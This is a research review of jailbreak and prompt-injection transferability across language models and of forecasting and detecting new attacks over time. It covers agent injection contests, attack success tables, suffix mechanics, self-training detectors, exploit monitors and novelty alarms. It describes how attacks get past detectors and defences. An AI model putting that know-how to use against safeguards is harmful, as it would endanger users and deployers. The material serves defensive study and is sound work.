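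Attacks might transfer well even between dissimilar models because some prompts work better than others on almost every model. If role-play usually works and encoded text usually fails, their strength on one model will usually show which works better on another. One could test this by predicting a prompt's success on a new model from its average strength across many models, then checking how much the prediction improves when it includes the similarity between the original and new models.

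AUROC measures only ranking, so nearly all the attacks could fail on the second model even with "strong transfer" in this sense.

The sample is also smaller than it looks, because averaging the two directions for each pair of models reduces the 380 ordered pairs from twenty models to 190 distinct values. Angell and colleagues report a much tighter relationship among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of their models are that large, which leaves 15 distinct pairs. Three of those six are 70-billion-parameter Llamas. The team also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look somewhat stronger than it would on new models.

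Researchers tested whether similarity causes transfer by making models more alike through distillation, training one model (the student) on another's outputs (the teacher's). These outputs were all answers to harmless prompts. The student was also trained on its own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours per prompt to 59. After distillation, attacks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs tested.

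This is better evidence than the correlation that similarity causes transfer, but distillation may change more than similarity, including which attacks are strong on the student. If it made the student harder to break, only the most powerful attacks would still count as strong, and those would probably do better on the teacher even if the models were no more similar. Transfer also didn't closely follow similarity during training. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at a single layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

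Transfer also depends on the kind of attack. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, a later version of the study, reports that attacks giving the model a persona transfer far more often than attacks using a cipher. Its proposed explanation is that natural language exploits representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models. A simpler possibility is that many of the models can't decode the ciphers, which researchers could test with harmless requests in the same ciphers.

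### Placing a model by its answers

Comparing activations requires access to a model's internals, which developers of closed models don't usually give. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, compare only the models' answers. They collected answers from 82 models from 24 providers to 2,622 prompts, mostly attacks. Their method works like this:

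1. Send a few randomly chosen prompts to the new model, and look up the other models' stored answers to the same prompts.
2. Convert every answer into an embedding.
3. Calculate how far apart each pair of models is.
4. Place the models on a map, normally with eight dimensions, so that distances on the map are close to the calculated ones.
5. Predict the new model's overall attack success rate from its position and the known rates of the other models.

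The distance between models $a$ and $b$ over $m$ prompts is

$$D_{ab}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \mu_{aj}-\mu_{bj}\rVert^2},$$

where $\mu_{aj}$ is the average embedding of model $a$'s answers to prompt $j$. If the answers of two models are 3 units apart on one prompt and 4 on another, the distance is $\sqrt{(9+16)/2}\approx3.5$.

Helm and colleagues then combine the forecast from the map with the success rate that the few prompts themselves produced:

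$$\text{forecast}=\alpha\cdot(\text{rate on the sampled prompts})+(1-\alpha)\cdot(\text{forecast from the map}).$$

The test repeatedly split the 79 models with complete data into 50 for training and 29 for testing. One task was to identify the quarter of models most susceptible to attack. The score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages the share of flagged models that belong in that quarter as the threshold for flagging loosens. Random guessing would score about 0.25. The combined forecast scored 0.84 with 10 prompts and 0.94 with 50, about 98% fewer than the full set.

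Most of the 0.94 comes from testing the new model directly. The combined forecast gives the success rate measured in that test 84% of the weight when the test uses 50 prompts, and 17% when it uses one. Adding the map reduces the average error in the predicted success rate by 5.2 percentage points with 5 prompts, 2.4 with 10 and only 0.3 with 50, so a defender who can test 50 prompts hardly needs it. The map helps more with 5 prompts because a success rate measured on so few can easily be off by 20 points, and similar models then provide information that the sample doesn't.

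Helm and colleagues also compared the map with a simple rule, the Rasch model from educational testing. It assigns each model $i$ a susceptibility $\theta_i$ and each prompt $j$ a difficulty $d_j$, and the chance of success is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-d_j)}}.$$

The rule assumes that prompts rank in the same order of difficulty on every model, which can't be exactly right, since Wei and colleagues' encoded request did better than their role-play prompt on Claude and worse on GPT-4. Even so, the rule predicted better than the map alone with 10 or more prompts. Combining the rule, the map and the sampled rate gave the lowest error of the methods that query the new model. With 5 prompts, the combination's average error was 10.8 points, compared with 12.5 for the rule alone.

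These forecasts predict a model's overall susceptibility, not whether a particular attack will work. Attacks could succeed 30% of the time on each of two models, but with entirely different prompts. In principle, one could forecast whether a recorded attack will work on a new model from its results on that model's neighbours, or from the prompt's Rasch difficulty. But Helm and colleagues evaluated only predictions of success rates, so the 0.94 provides no evidence about how well either method would work. Neither method could be used for an attack that isn't on record, because it would have no results on the neighbours and no difficulty estimate.

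The main judge was also one of the crude ones that only check for refusal phrases. A language-model judge gave lower success rates but ranked the models similarly (the two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.86), and the map kept its advantage with few prompts. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than the rates.

The same approach works for different versions of one product. Helm and colleagues gave a small Gemma model 100 different system prompts, which varied in features such as tone, role and safety rules. The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%, so attack results under one system prompt may be a poor guide to results under another. The combined forecast identified the most susceptible quarter of the versions with a score of 0.73 using 10 prompts and 0.86 using 50.

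Models close together on the map also tended to benefit from the same defence. The team put an example of a refused request before each user message and chose the example that worked best on a given model. An example chosen on the nearest model reduced attack success by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 for one chosen on another model from the same provider. With the language-model judge, the figures were 22.1 and 21.2, so the advantage over matching providers may be small. The defence also reduced how often models answered harmless prompts, from 73% to 41% on the models for which the examples were chosen.

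### Attacks through images

Similarity seems to matter much more for attacks that use images. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models that read both images and text. They used automated search to find images that made a model answer harmful requests. The images always worked on the models used in the search, but hardly ever on others. Searching against eight models at once didn't help, and neither did choosing a target with the same vision component or language model.

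Partial transfer occurred only between nearly identical models. In one test, the source and target started from the same components, but the target's training included extra data. The attack image raised the target's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the source. In another test, the target was the source after two more passes through the same training data. Its score under attack was about 40%, not much above the 30% it had without one.

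Transfer became strong for most targets when the attack images were optimized against eight near-copies of the target. But the images still failed on a model that differed only in being trained in two stages instead of one. Schaeffer and colleagues had no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so a defender couldn't have predicted this exception from their results.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Models receive text in much the same form, but each converts images into its own internal representation, so an attack through an image acts more like a direct change to the activations than a change to the text.

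Two networks whose outputs match on every input can still respond differently to the same change in their representations. Suppose the first computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation of the input $x$. The second represents the input as $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix, and uses the weights $Q^{\top}w$, so the two matrices cancel. Any change to $x$ affects both outputs equally, but adding $\delta$ to the representation changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$.

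For example, let $w=(1,0)$ and $\delta=(1,0)$, and let $Q$ be a quarter turn. The first network's output rises by 1 and the second's doesn't change. If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions and the attack is optimised on the first network, the average size of its effect on the second is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times its effect on the first. With 4,096 dimensions this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to be in the wrong direction as in the right one.

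Angell and colleagues' measure would give these two networks a similarity of 1, because a rotation doesn't change which prompts are neighbours. Yet an attack on the representation would almost certainly fail to transfer between them. Goodman's question about similarity therefore applies to models too. Agreement about neighbours may be the right measure for text attacks, but an attack on representations transfers only if the directions line up.

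The proof doesn't show that text attacks will transfer between real models, which don't compute the same function. When Gupta and colleagues optimised a text suffix on two vision-language models, it succeeded from 0% to 100% of the time on the others, and tended to do better on those built on the same language model. Gupta and colleagues also transferred image jailbreaks between models that represented images in closely aligned ways. This fits the 2024 results. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the 2026 version of the paper, calls geometric alignment the deciding mechanism.

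### Which suffixes carry over

In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied what predicts whether a suffix found by automated search for one request or model will work on another. They generated 10,000 suffixes for each of two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, and used 100 existing suffixes for each of two larger models, Vicuna and Llama 2.

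How similar two requests were in meaning only weakly predicted whether a suffix made for one would work on the other. On Llama 2, greater similarity by one measure went with slightly less success. Some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others.

The best predictor of success was how far the suffix pushed the model's activations away from the refusal direction. When this push was one standard deviation larger, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high on Llama 3.2, 3.4 times on Qwen and 4.6 times on Llama 2. On Vicuna, the odds were almost the same until the analysis took other features into account. Success was also more likely when the suffix moved the activations further in directions perpendicular to the refusal direction.

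These results agree with Luo and colleagues' finding that, within one kind of attack, the attempts that look least harmful to the model succeed more often. But a regression using the push, the perpendicular movement and the request's original position still left much unexplained. Its pseudo-$R^2$ was between 0.07 and 0.28 on the four models, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average success rate.

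Suffixes made on Llama 3.2, the harder of the two small models to break, worked better on Qwen than suffixes made on Qwen did on Llama. The same internal features predicted success when Llama suffixes were tried on Qwen. When Qwen suffixes were tried on Llama, none of these features had a statistically significant effect, probably because so few of the suffixes worked.

### Transfer between agents

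Public contests show a similar asymmetry for prompt injections against agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a contest held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 of their roughly 1.8 million attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

The organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the attacks made most models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attempts brought this close to 100% for most models. Attacks that had beaten robust models worked well on weaker ones. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, also tended to be vulnerable to the same attacks, which is some evidence that whether an attack transfers depends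 on how similar the models are as well as how robust they are.

Dziemian and colleagues did the same with 2,679 successful indirect injections from their later contest. Robustness here means a low success rate in that contest:

| Model on which the attacks first succeeded | Success rate on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (most robust) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5; above 10% on all others |
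| Qwen3 VL 235B (among the most vulnerable) | 0% on Opus 4.5; 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

The top row is based on only 44 attacks, so each percentage in it has a margin of error of up to about 15 points. The difference from the bottom row is still far too large to be chance. The transfer rates in the top row are also high given that attacks often failed when rerun on their original model.

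Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses. This may be true, but differences in attack strength alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose attack strengths are spread evenly from 0 to 10, a weak model resists anything below 3, and a robust model resists anything below 9. Then every attack that beats the robust model also beats the weak one, but only one in seven of the attacks that beat the weak model also beats the robust one. This example assumes only that attacks rank in the same order of strength against both models, not that the models share any particular weakness.

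Under either explanation, an attack that beats a robust model should concern almost every defender, but success against a weak model is little evidence that an attack will beat robust ones. The contest probably makes transfer look somewhat easier, because entrants could take an attack that had worked on one model and adapt it to others.

A newer model from the same developer can also be much harder to attack. The collected injections succeeded 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. Some of this gap exists because the collection included attacks found on the older model but none found on the newer one.

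Capability predicted robustness poorly in both contests, although the capability-gap rule implies that more capable targets should resist attacks better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports a weak tendency for more capable models to be more robust, with large exceptions. For example, o3-mini and o4-mini are similarly capable but differed substantially in robustness. Letting models reason for longer didn't consistently improve robustness either.

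In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the correlation between a model's score on a hard science exam and its attack success rate was −0.31. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with a fairly strong negative relationship or none. Within the Claude family, the more capable models were more robust: attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku, 1.0% on Sonnet and 0.5% on Opus. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the exam, and attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability.

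## Attacks in order of time, from real users and public contests

A defender who switches models can rerun recorded attacks on the new one, but can't test against attacks that haven't appeared yet. The closest substitute is to train a detector on everything recorded before a cutoff date and test it on everything recorded after. A random split lets the detector learn from attacks that appeared later than the ones in its test. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) calls this temporal bias and lists it as one of two biases that invalidate a large fraction of published detection results. Most security benchmarks have no usable dates, so their users can't avoid this bias.

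### Ten months of jailbreaks

Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, all dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts are real requests people sent to a public chatbot. The team checked about 900 of the jailbreaks by hand, most of them from forums and prompt-sharing sites.

The other 3,000 jailbreaks are simulated. The team took 76 exploits from archived copies of a website where users voted on jailbreaks, then drew ten a day at random. About half the draws favoured exploits with the most votes, to imitate novices, and the rest favoured those gaining votes fastest, to imitate experienced users. The team added a different harmful request to each exploit that came without one.

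Each of the 76 exploits appears about 40 times on average, so a "later" attack may be new only in its payload. The collection also leaves out jailbreaks that take several messages and those written for a single request.

To find jailbreaks among the prompts labeled harmless, the team ran each prompt through a Mistral model and read the 1,200 that produced a response flagged as harmful. They found 54 more jailbreaks, but any that failed against Mistral would have kept the label "harmless".

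The team fine-tuned a small Llama model on the first month. The model missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later. In a four-week window, 5.5% is only about 20 attacks. Because exploits repeat, one or two unfamiliar exploits could account for most of those misses.

This decline is much smaller than most of the drops on held-out datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, the first-month detector missed 2.0% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while Meta's PromptGuard, trained on other data, missed 13.1%. PromptGuard is also a far smaller model, which may explain part of the gap, but the result is consistent with the idea that detectors handle later attacks from a collection they were trained on better than attacks from a new collection.

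Ten months is also a short period. *DRIFT* (2026) tests detectors for the web addresses that malware generates automatically, on data up to 2025. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of the addresses from later years, and those trained on 2023 data degraded rapidly within a year or two.

### Retraining a detector on its own labels

The obvious remedy is to retrain the detector as new attacks arrive, but somebody has to label them. Piet and colleagues tried letting the detector do it, a method called self-training:

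1. Train the detector on one month of prompts labelled by people.
2. Use it to label the next week's prompts.
3. Add those prompts to the training data, as if the labels were correct, and retrain.
4. Repeat every week.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%. Retraining on correct labels for every prompt did no better.

A detector can improve by learning from its own guesses. Suppose every attack has a position on a line, and the detector recognises anything within 1 unit of an attack it already knows. If attacks move 0.5 units a week, the detector labels each week's attacks correctly, learns from those labels, and can then recognise the next week's. After 20 weeks the attacks are 10 units from where they started, much too far for the original detector to recognise.

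Suppose an attack appears 3 units away from all the others. The detector labels it harmless, and retraining on that label reinforces the mistake. The same problem occurs when the detector is retrained only monthly, because attacks move 2 units in four weeks.

Piet and colleagues' results follow this pattern. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%:

| Initial data | Retraining | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
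|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 3.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With one week of initial data and monthly retraining, self-training on the detector's own labels barely helped, while training on correct labels still worked. The new prompts therefore contained enough information for the detector to keep up, and errors in its own labels caused the failure. With a full month of initial data, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining in the last month of the collection.

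At a false positive rate of 1%, the detectors that started from one week of data did slightly worse with self-training than without it. The difference could be noise, because the team ran these variations only once, and in the main experiment the result for the detector that was never retrained had a margin of error of 2 percentage points.

To save computing time, the team also tried retraining the detector only on the prompts it was least certain about. When retrained on the least certain 10%, it missed 3.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when retrained on all the prompts. The least certain prompts are the most likely to be mislabeled, so label errors probably made up more of the training data.

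To test the effect of a sudden change, the team ran the self-trained detector on attacks from AutoDAN and GCG, two automated methods that are not in the collection. It caught 10% of the AutoDAN attacks and 14% of the GCG attacks that had produced harmful responses. If such attacks had arrived in ordinary traffic, the detector would have added most of them to its training data as harmless prompts. A defender who relies on self-training therefore needs a separate way to detect when the labels have become unreliable, such as an alarm for attacks from unknown sources.

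### Testing what an exploit does

Piet and colleagues' second method, the active monitor, ignores what an attack looks like. It relies on a general rule: a reusable exploit should make a model answer many different harmful requests. The monitor works in three steps:

1. It considers only prompts whose response a moderation tool flags as harmful.
2. A language model separates the suspected exploit from its payload.
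3. The monitor combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each about a different type of harm, and runs them on a Mistral model. If the responses contain at least five types of harm, it flags the exploit.

A long prompt written for one purpose can make the model ignore the substituted request and answer the original one every time. This produces ten harmful responses but only one type of harm. The monitor avoids flagging such prompts by mistake because it counts types of harm rather than harmful responses.

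At a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful responses. (The paper's introduction gives 4.1% as the share caught, but its results table shows 95.9% caught.) It missed 18.5% of all jailbreak attempts, including failed ones, but this matters less because the monitor is meant to find attacks that work.

The monitor was less accurate than the self-trained detector on familiar jailbreaks but much better on the two automated methods:

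| Attacks that produced harmful responses | Self-trained detector | Active monitor |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 10% caught | 51% caught |
| GCG | 14% caught | 79% caught |

Its accuracy also stayed constant over the ten months, as expected of a rule about effects. Most of its misses on the automated attacks happened because the second step couldn't separate the payload from an exploit made partly of nonsense.

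In the main collection, 57% of the attacks that the detector missed produced harmful responses, and the monitor caught 75% of those. These percentages match a total of only seven misses, four of them harmful, of which the monitor caught three, so they are less reliable than they may seem.

This method comes closer than the other detectors to determining whether an attack will succeed, but it does so by running the attack. It can't help with the first use of an exploit, because it starts from a harmful response that the model has already given. Piet and colleagues argue that catching an exploit after its first success still helps, because a popular exploit will soon be used again. It helps less if the first success causes most of the harm.

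The answer also depends on the model used for testing. An exploit that works on a well-defended production model will probably work on Mistral too, judging by how attacks transferred in the public contests. But an exploit that depends on an encoding only the stronger model can decode would fail on Mistral, so the monitor would clear it.

### An injection contest in two phases

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) provides attacks, with their dates, from a contest in which entrants wrote emails meant to make an email assistant send a message its user hadn't requested. Entrants knew in general how the defences worked, and after each attempt they learned which steps had succeeded. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The organisers then strengthened the defences and ran a second phase in March and April.

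The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. The released data include failed submissions, dates and team identifiers, so they are one of the few records suitable for training a predictor of success and testing it on a later period. Abdelnabi and colleagues used the data to test detectors and to replay attacks on other models.

In the first phase, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded completely, meaning that the assistant retrieved the email, no detector flagged it and the assistant sent the right message. But on the task the organisers designed to be hardest, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60% of the teams that tried eventually beat a text classifier, and 17% beat all the defences combined. Teams that beat the text classifier needed 89 attempts on average before their first success, compared with 506 for teams that beat a language model prompted to detect injections. A low success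 rate per attempt is therefore a poor predictor of whether a persistent attacker will succeed.

The first phase also allows an unusual comparison of detection and success, because the organisers ran the assistant even on emails that a detector had flagged. The assistant tried to send a message in 19% of flagged cases but only 4% of unflagged ones. Unlike in Luo and colleagues' study, the attacks that looked more suspicious were also more effective. Abdelnabi and colleagues see a trade-off between avoiding detection and controlling the assistant.

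The real trade-off is probably smaller than it appears from these figures. Some unflagged emails were harmless tests of the detectors. The unflagged group also includes every submission against a defence that marks email text as data but never flags anything. With one of the two assistant models, that defence stopped nearly all attacks on three of the four tasks.

After the contest, the team ran the same detectors on all attacks from each phase that had made the assistant try to send a message:

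| Detector | Phase 1 attacks caught | Phase 2 attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, older version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| Probe on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| Probe on Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| Probe on Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Prompted language model | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The later attacks were harder for the text classifiers to detect but easier for the probes, which compare a model's activations before and after it reads the emails. Whether attacks become harder to detect over time therefore depends on what the detector measures. Perhaps the probes did better because the second-phase assistant had stronger instructions to ignore commands in emails, so only attacks that drastically changed its task could succeed, and the probes are designed to detect such changes. The organisers changed too much between phases for the data to confirm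 this.

One of the changes was a blocklist that predicts purely from past cases. It stores sentences from successful first-phase attacks and blocks any new sentence whose embedding is close enough to a stored one. How close is close enough may differ from sentence to sentence, so the team had a language model paraphrase each stored sentence $s$ and set a separate cutoff at the distance of the farthest paraphrase:

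$$\theta_s=\max_i\, d(s,s^{(i)}).$$

If three paraphrases are at distances of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.22 from $s$, the list blocks anything within 0.22 of $s$. With $k$ paraphrases, the chance that one more from the same model falls outside the cutoff is at most $1/(k+1)$, or 5% for 19 paraphrases, because each of the $k+1$ is equally likely to be the farthest. The guarantee doesn't cover variations that people write themselves, especially if they are trying to get past the list.

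In the second phase, nobody beat GPT-4o-mini with all defences active. The blocklist may have contributed, but the organisers had also updated the classifier, the probes, the detection prompt and the assistant's instructions.

The contest's attacks, replayed on models that hadn't taken part, succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini and 23% on GPT-5. On Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injections, they succeeded 32% of the time, compared with under 5% for attacks from older benchmarks built from fixed templates. These rates count any unauthorised attempt to send a message as a success, so they can't be compared with the figure of under 1% for complete successes.

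### Injections found on real websites

Injections on ordinary websites differ from those written by contest entrants, who try hard to win. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports about 15,400 confirmed injections from a search of 1.2 billion web addresses in an October 2025 archive and two databases of internet-connected servers. Of these injections, 95% came from 54 templates. In 5,200 trials, the 13 models tested complied at most 8% of the time when they received the page as plain text, and about 1% or less when they also received its structure.

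This repetition is weaker evidence than it seems that past cases can predict new ones, because the search was biased towards finding it. The team looked for 3,963 phrases based on known attacks, so it could not find injections in unfamiliar wording. The number of copies is also a poor measure of how many people use a technique. For example, one template appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to only two sites.

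Google also searched a public web archive for known attacks, and most of its early matches were harmless, such as research papers and security articles about injections. According to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, Google saw a 32% relative increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Most of what it found looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, who did not use the advanced techniques in recent research.

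The most recent dated record comes from pages that a deployed browser agent read between September 2025 and September 2026. In *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), each injection has labels for its type, its place on the page and its goal. A combination of the three counts as new if no earlier quarter contained it:

| Quarter | Distinct injections | New combinations | New combinations per 1,000 injections |
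|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 only | 1,573 | 202 | 128 |
| October–December 2025 | 13,500 | 279 | 21 |
| January–March 2026 | 4,281 | 42 | 10 |
| April–June 2026 | 7,437 | 72 | 10 |
| July–21 September 2026 | 3,761 | 19 | 5 |

New combinations keep appearing, as Chen and colleagues emphasise, but this would happen even if attackers had invented nothing. The 24 types, 18 places and 6 goals allow 2,592 combinations, and rare ones will keep turning up as the sample grows. The last column suggests that most injections in 2026 combined familiar elements, though there may also have been new techniques within a category, which the labels would hide.

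The mix of techniques changed more clearly. Attempts to give the agent a new role rose from 21% of distinct injections in late 2025 to 35% in the third quarter of 2026. A detector that handles these badly would have done worse over the year even if no new techniques had appeared. The paper doesn't report splitting its training and test data by date, so its detectors' high scores aren't evidence of how well they would handle later attacks.

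The injections achieved the attacker's full goal in 0.5% to 4% of tasks when replayed unchanged against seven agents. Partial compliance was more common. In a separate test that counted following any part of an injection, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the injection on about 20% of pages and also correctly flagged those same pages when asked to look for attacks. Across 15 models, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones it could detect.

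This record is also filtered. It includes only pages that the agent's classifier or one of 25 text patterns flagged, so it can't show an increase in attacks that evade both.

### What the records leave out

Public collections of jailbreaks mostly contain attacks that worked, because few people share failures. Suppose people try technique A 1,000 times with a 5% success rate, and technique B 100 times with a 30% success rate. If they post only the successes, the collection has 50 examples of A and 30 of B, so A looks stronger even though it works less often. Votes add to the problem because popular exploits attract more users, which leads to more votes.

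Publicity also makes an attack more likely to stop working. Piet and colleagues note that developers train new models against known jailbreaks, so the best-documented successes may be the first to become outdated. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that prompt injection isn't a problem you solve and move on from.

This makes forecasting success harder than detecting attacks. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's label never changes, which is reasonable if the label is "jailbreak" or "harmless". But a recorded outcome may no longer hold after a developer retrains the target model, and self-training on recorded outcomes would not reveal the change.

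Attackers may also keep their best exploits to themselves. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* models an attacker who can use a jailbreak now or save it for a more capable model. The chance that it still works halves every $h$ months, and its value grows by one unit each time model capability doubles, which takes $\tau$ months. The expected value of waiting $\Delta$ months is

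$$U(\Delta)=2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right),$$

which is highest at $\Delta^*=h/\ln 2-\tau$, or at zero if that is negative.

The essay uses 4.3 months as the current doubling time. If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait about 13 months. By then it has a 47% chance of still working but would be worth four times as much if it did, so waiting nearly doubles its expected value. With a half-life of three months or less, the attacker has almost no reason to wait.

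The model shows that holding back jailbreaks can be rational, but it isn't evidence that anyone does so. It assumes that the attacker is patient and doesn't need the money now, and that a jailbreak's value grows linearly. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks. If they are, today's public record understates what defenders will face when stronger models arrive, and reweighting the recorded cases can't correct for attacks that nobody has seen.

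Chen and colleagues point out that attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten many defences that passed tests with fixed attacks. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it, so their 0.3% miss rate doesn't apply to attackers who know about it and try to evade it.

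## Detecting when no past attack resembles the new one

Weighted averages and trained detectors both give a score even when no past attack resembles the new one, and that score can be wrong even when it indicates high confidence. A defender therefore needs a separate way to detect when a new attack is too different from past ones to predict from them.

The alarm that Qian and colleagues designed for this purpose processes a stream of attack prompts in these steps:

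1. Measure how far each new prompt's activations are from those of each known source.
2. Convert each distance into a p-value, which shows how unusual the prompt would be for that source.
3. For each source, average the evidence from the last ten prompts.
4. Keep only the average for the source that fits best.
5. Raise an alarm if this number stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

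### From distances to p-values

A model's activations contain thousands of numbers. Qian and colleagues reduce them to at most 32 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the known attacks vary most. If $z$ is the shortened list for a new prompt, and known source $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$, the distance score is

$$S_k=(z-\mu_k)^{\top}\,\Sigma_k^{-1}\,(z-\mu_k).$$

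The covariance gives less weight to differences in directions where the source varies a lot. For example, a prompt 3 units from the mean scores 9 if the source's standard deviation in that direction is 1, but only 1 if the standard deviation is 3.

The score alone doesn't show how unusual a prompt is, because activations needn't follow any standard distribution. A conformal p-value gets around this by comparing the new score with scores of prompts that certainly came from the source. The defender sets aside $n$ prompts from each known source, keeps them out of the calculation of $\mu_k$ and $\Sigma_k$, and scores them. The new prompt's p-value is

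$$p_k=\frac{1+\text{number of set-aside prompts that score at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

If four of the 99 set-aside prompts score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 5/100, or 0.05. If the new prompt comes from this source, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100 scores, so a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time. This limit holds for any distribution of scores and any distance, though a poor distance makes new sources harder to detect.

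The 5% false alarm rate is an average over possible choices of the set-aside prompts. All later p-values use the same 99 prompts, so an unlucky choice biases them all in the same direction. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, calculated how this affects a standard test that combines many p-values. If the test combines three times as many new points as there are set-aside ones, a nominal false alarm rate of 5% becomes about 20%. For ten new prompts and 99 set-aside ones, their formula gives about 6%, so the problem is small within a single window. Qian and colleagues also choose their threshold by counting false alarms on streams from known sources, rather than relying on the nominal rate.

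### Why the smallest evidence decides

The evidence against a source is $-\log p_k$. A p-value of 0.05 gives 3.0. With 99 set-aside prompts, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, which gives 4.6. Prompts that come from the source average about 1.

Suppose there are three known sources, and the averages over the last ten prompts are as follows:

| Where the prompts come from | Evidence against A | Evidence against B | Evidence against C | Smallest |
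|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 1.0 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| A new source | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Attacks from A look unusual compared with those from B and C, so an alarm triggered by strong evidence against any one source would go off on the first stream, even though nothing in it is new. Only the smallest value separates the two streams well. With a threshold of 2.39, which Qian and colleagues used in some of their tests, only the new source sets off the alarm.

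Averaging the p-values over all the sources detected 21% of new sources on short streams, compared with 47% for the full method. Some of that gap comes from the full method's requirement of three crossings in a row, which the averaging method apparently lacked. The smallest-evidence rule detected 38% without that requirement.

The method averages the evidence over ten prompts before it picks the best source, so a single source has to fit all ten. This can cause a false alarm when an attacker switches between two known sources. Suppose the window holds five prompts from each, and each prompt gives evidence of 1.0 against its own source and 3.8 against the other. The average against each source is then 2.4, just over the threshold. Qian and colleagues saw such false alarms after 507 of 10,640 switches between known sources. All of them came within 11 prompts of the switch, as expected, because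 three overlapping windows of ten cover only the last 12 prompts.

Requiring three crossings in a row made the alarm more sensitive here, even though the rule is stricter, because it removes so many accidental crossings that the defender can lower the threshold and stay within the same limits on false alarms. Detection on short streams was 21% with one crossing, 47% with three and 52% with four, though alarms came slightly later with four than with three.

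### How many prompts a guarantee needs

Qian and colleagues prove a lower bound on the chance of detection. The bound depends on the nearest-source separation, $\Delta$, which is the average evidence that the new source's prompts give against the best-fitting known source, minus the threshold. If that evidence averages 3.39 and the threshold is 2.39, $\Delta$ is 1.

Each prompt's evidence lies between 0 and $b=\log(n+1)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, the chance that an average over $W$ prompts falls below the threshold is at most $e^{-2W\Delta^2/b^2}$. This can go wrong for any of the $K$ known sources in any of the $L$ consecutive windows, so the chance of missing the new source is at most

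$$LK\,e^{-2W\Delta^2/b^2}.$$

To keep this below $\eta$, the window must satisfy

$$W\ \ge\ \frac{b^2}{2\Delta^2}\,\log\frac{LK}{\eta}.$$

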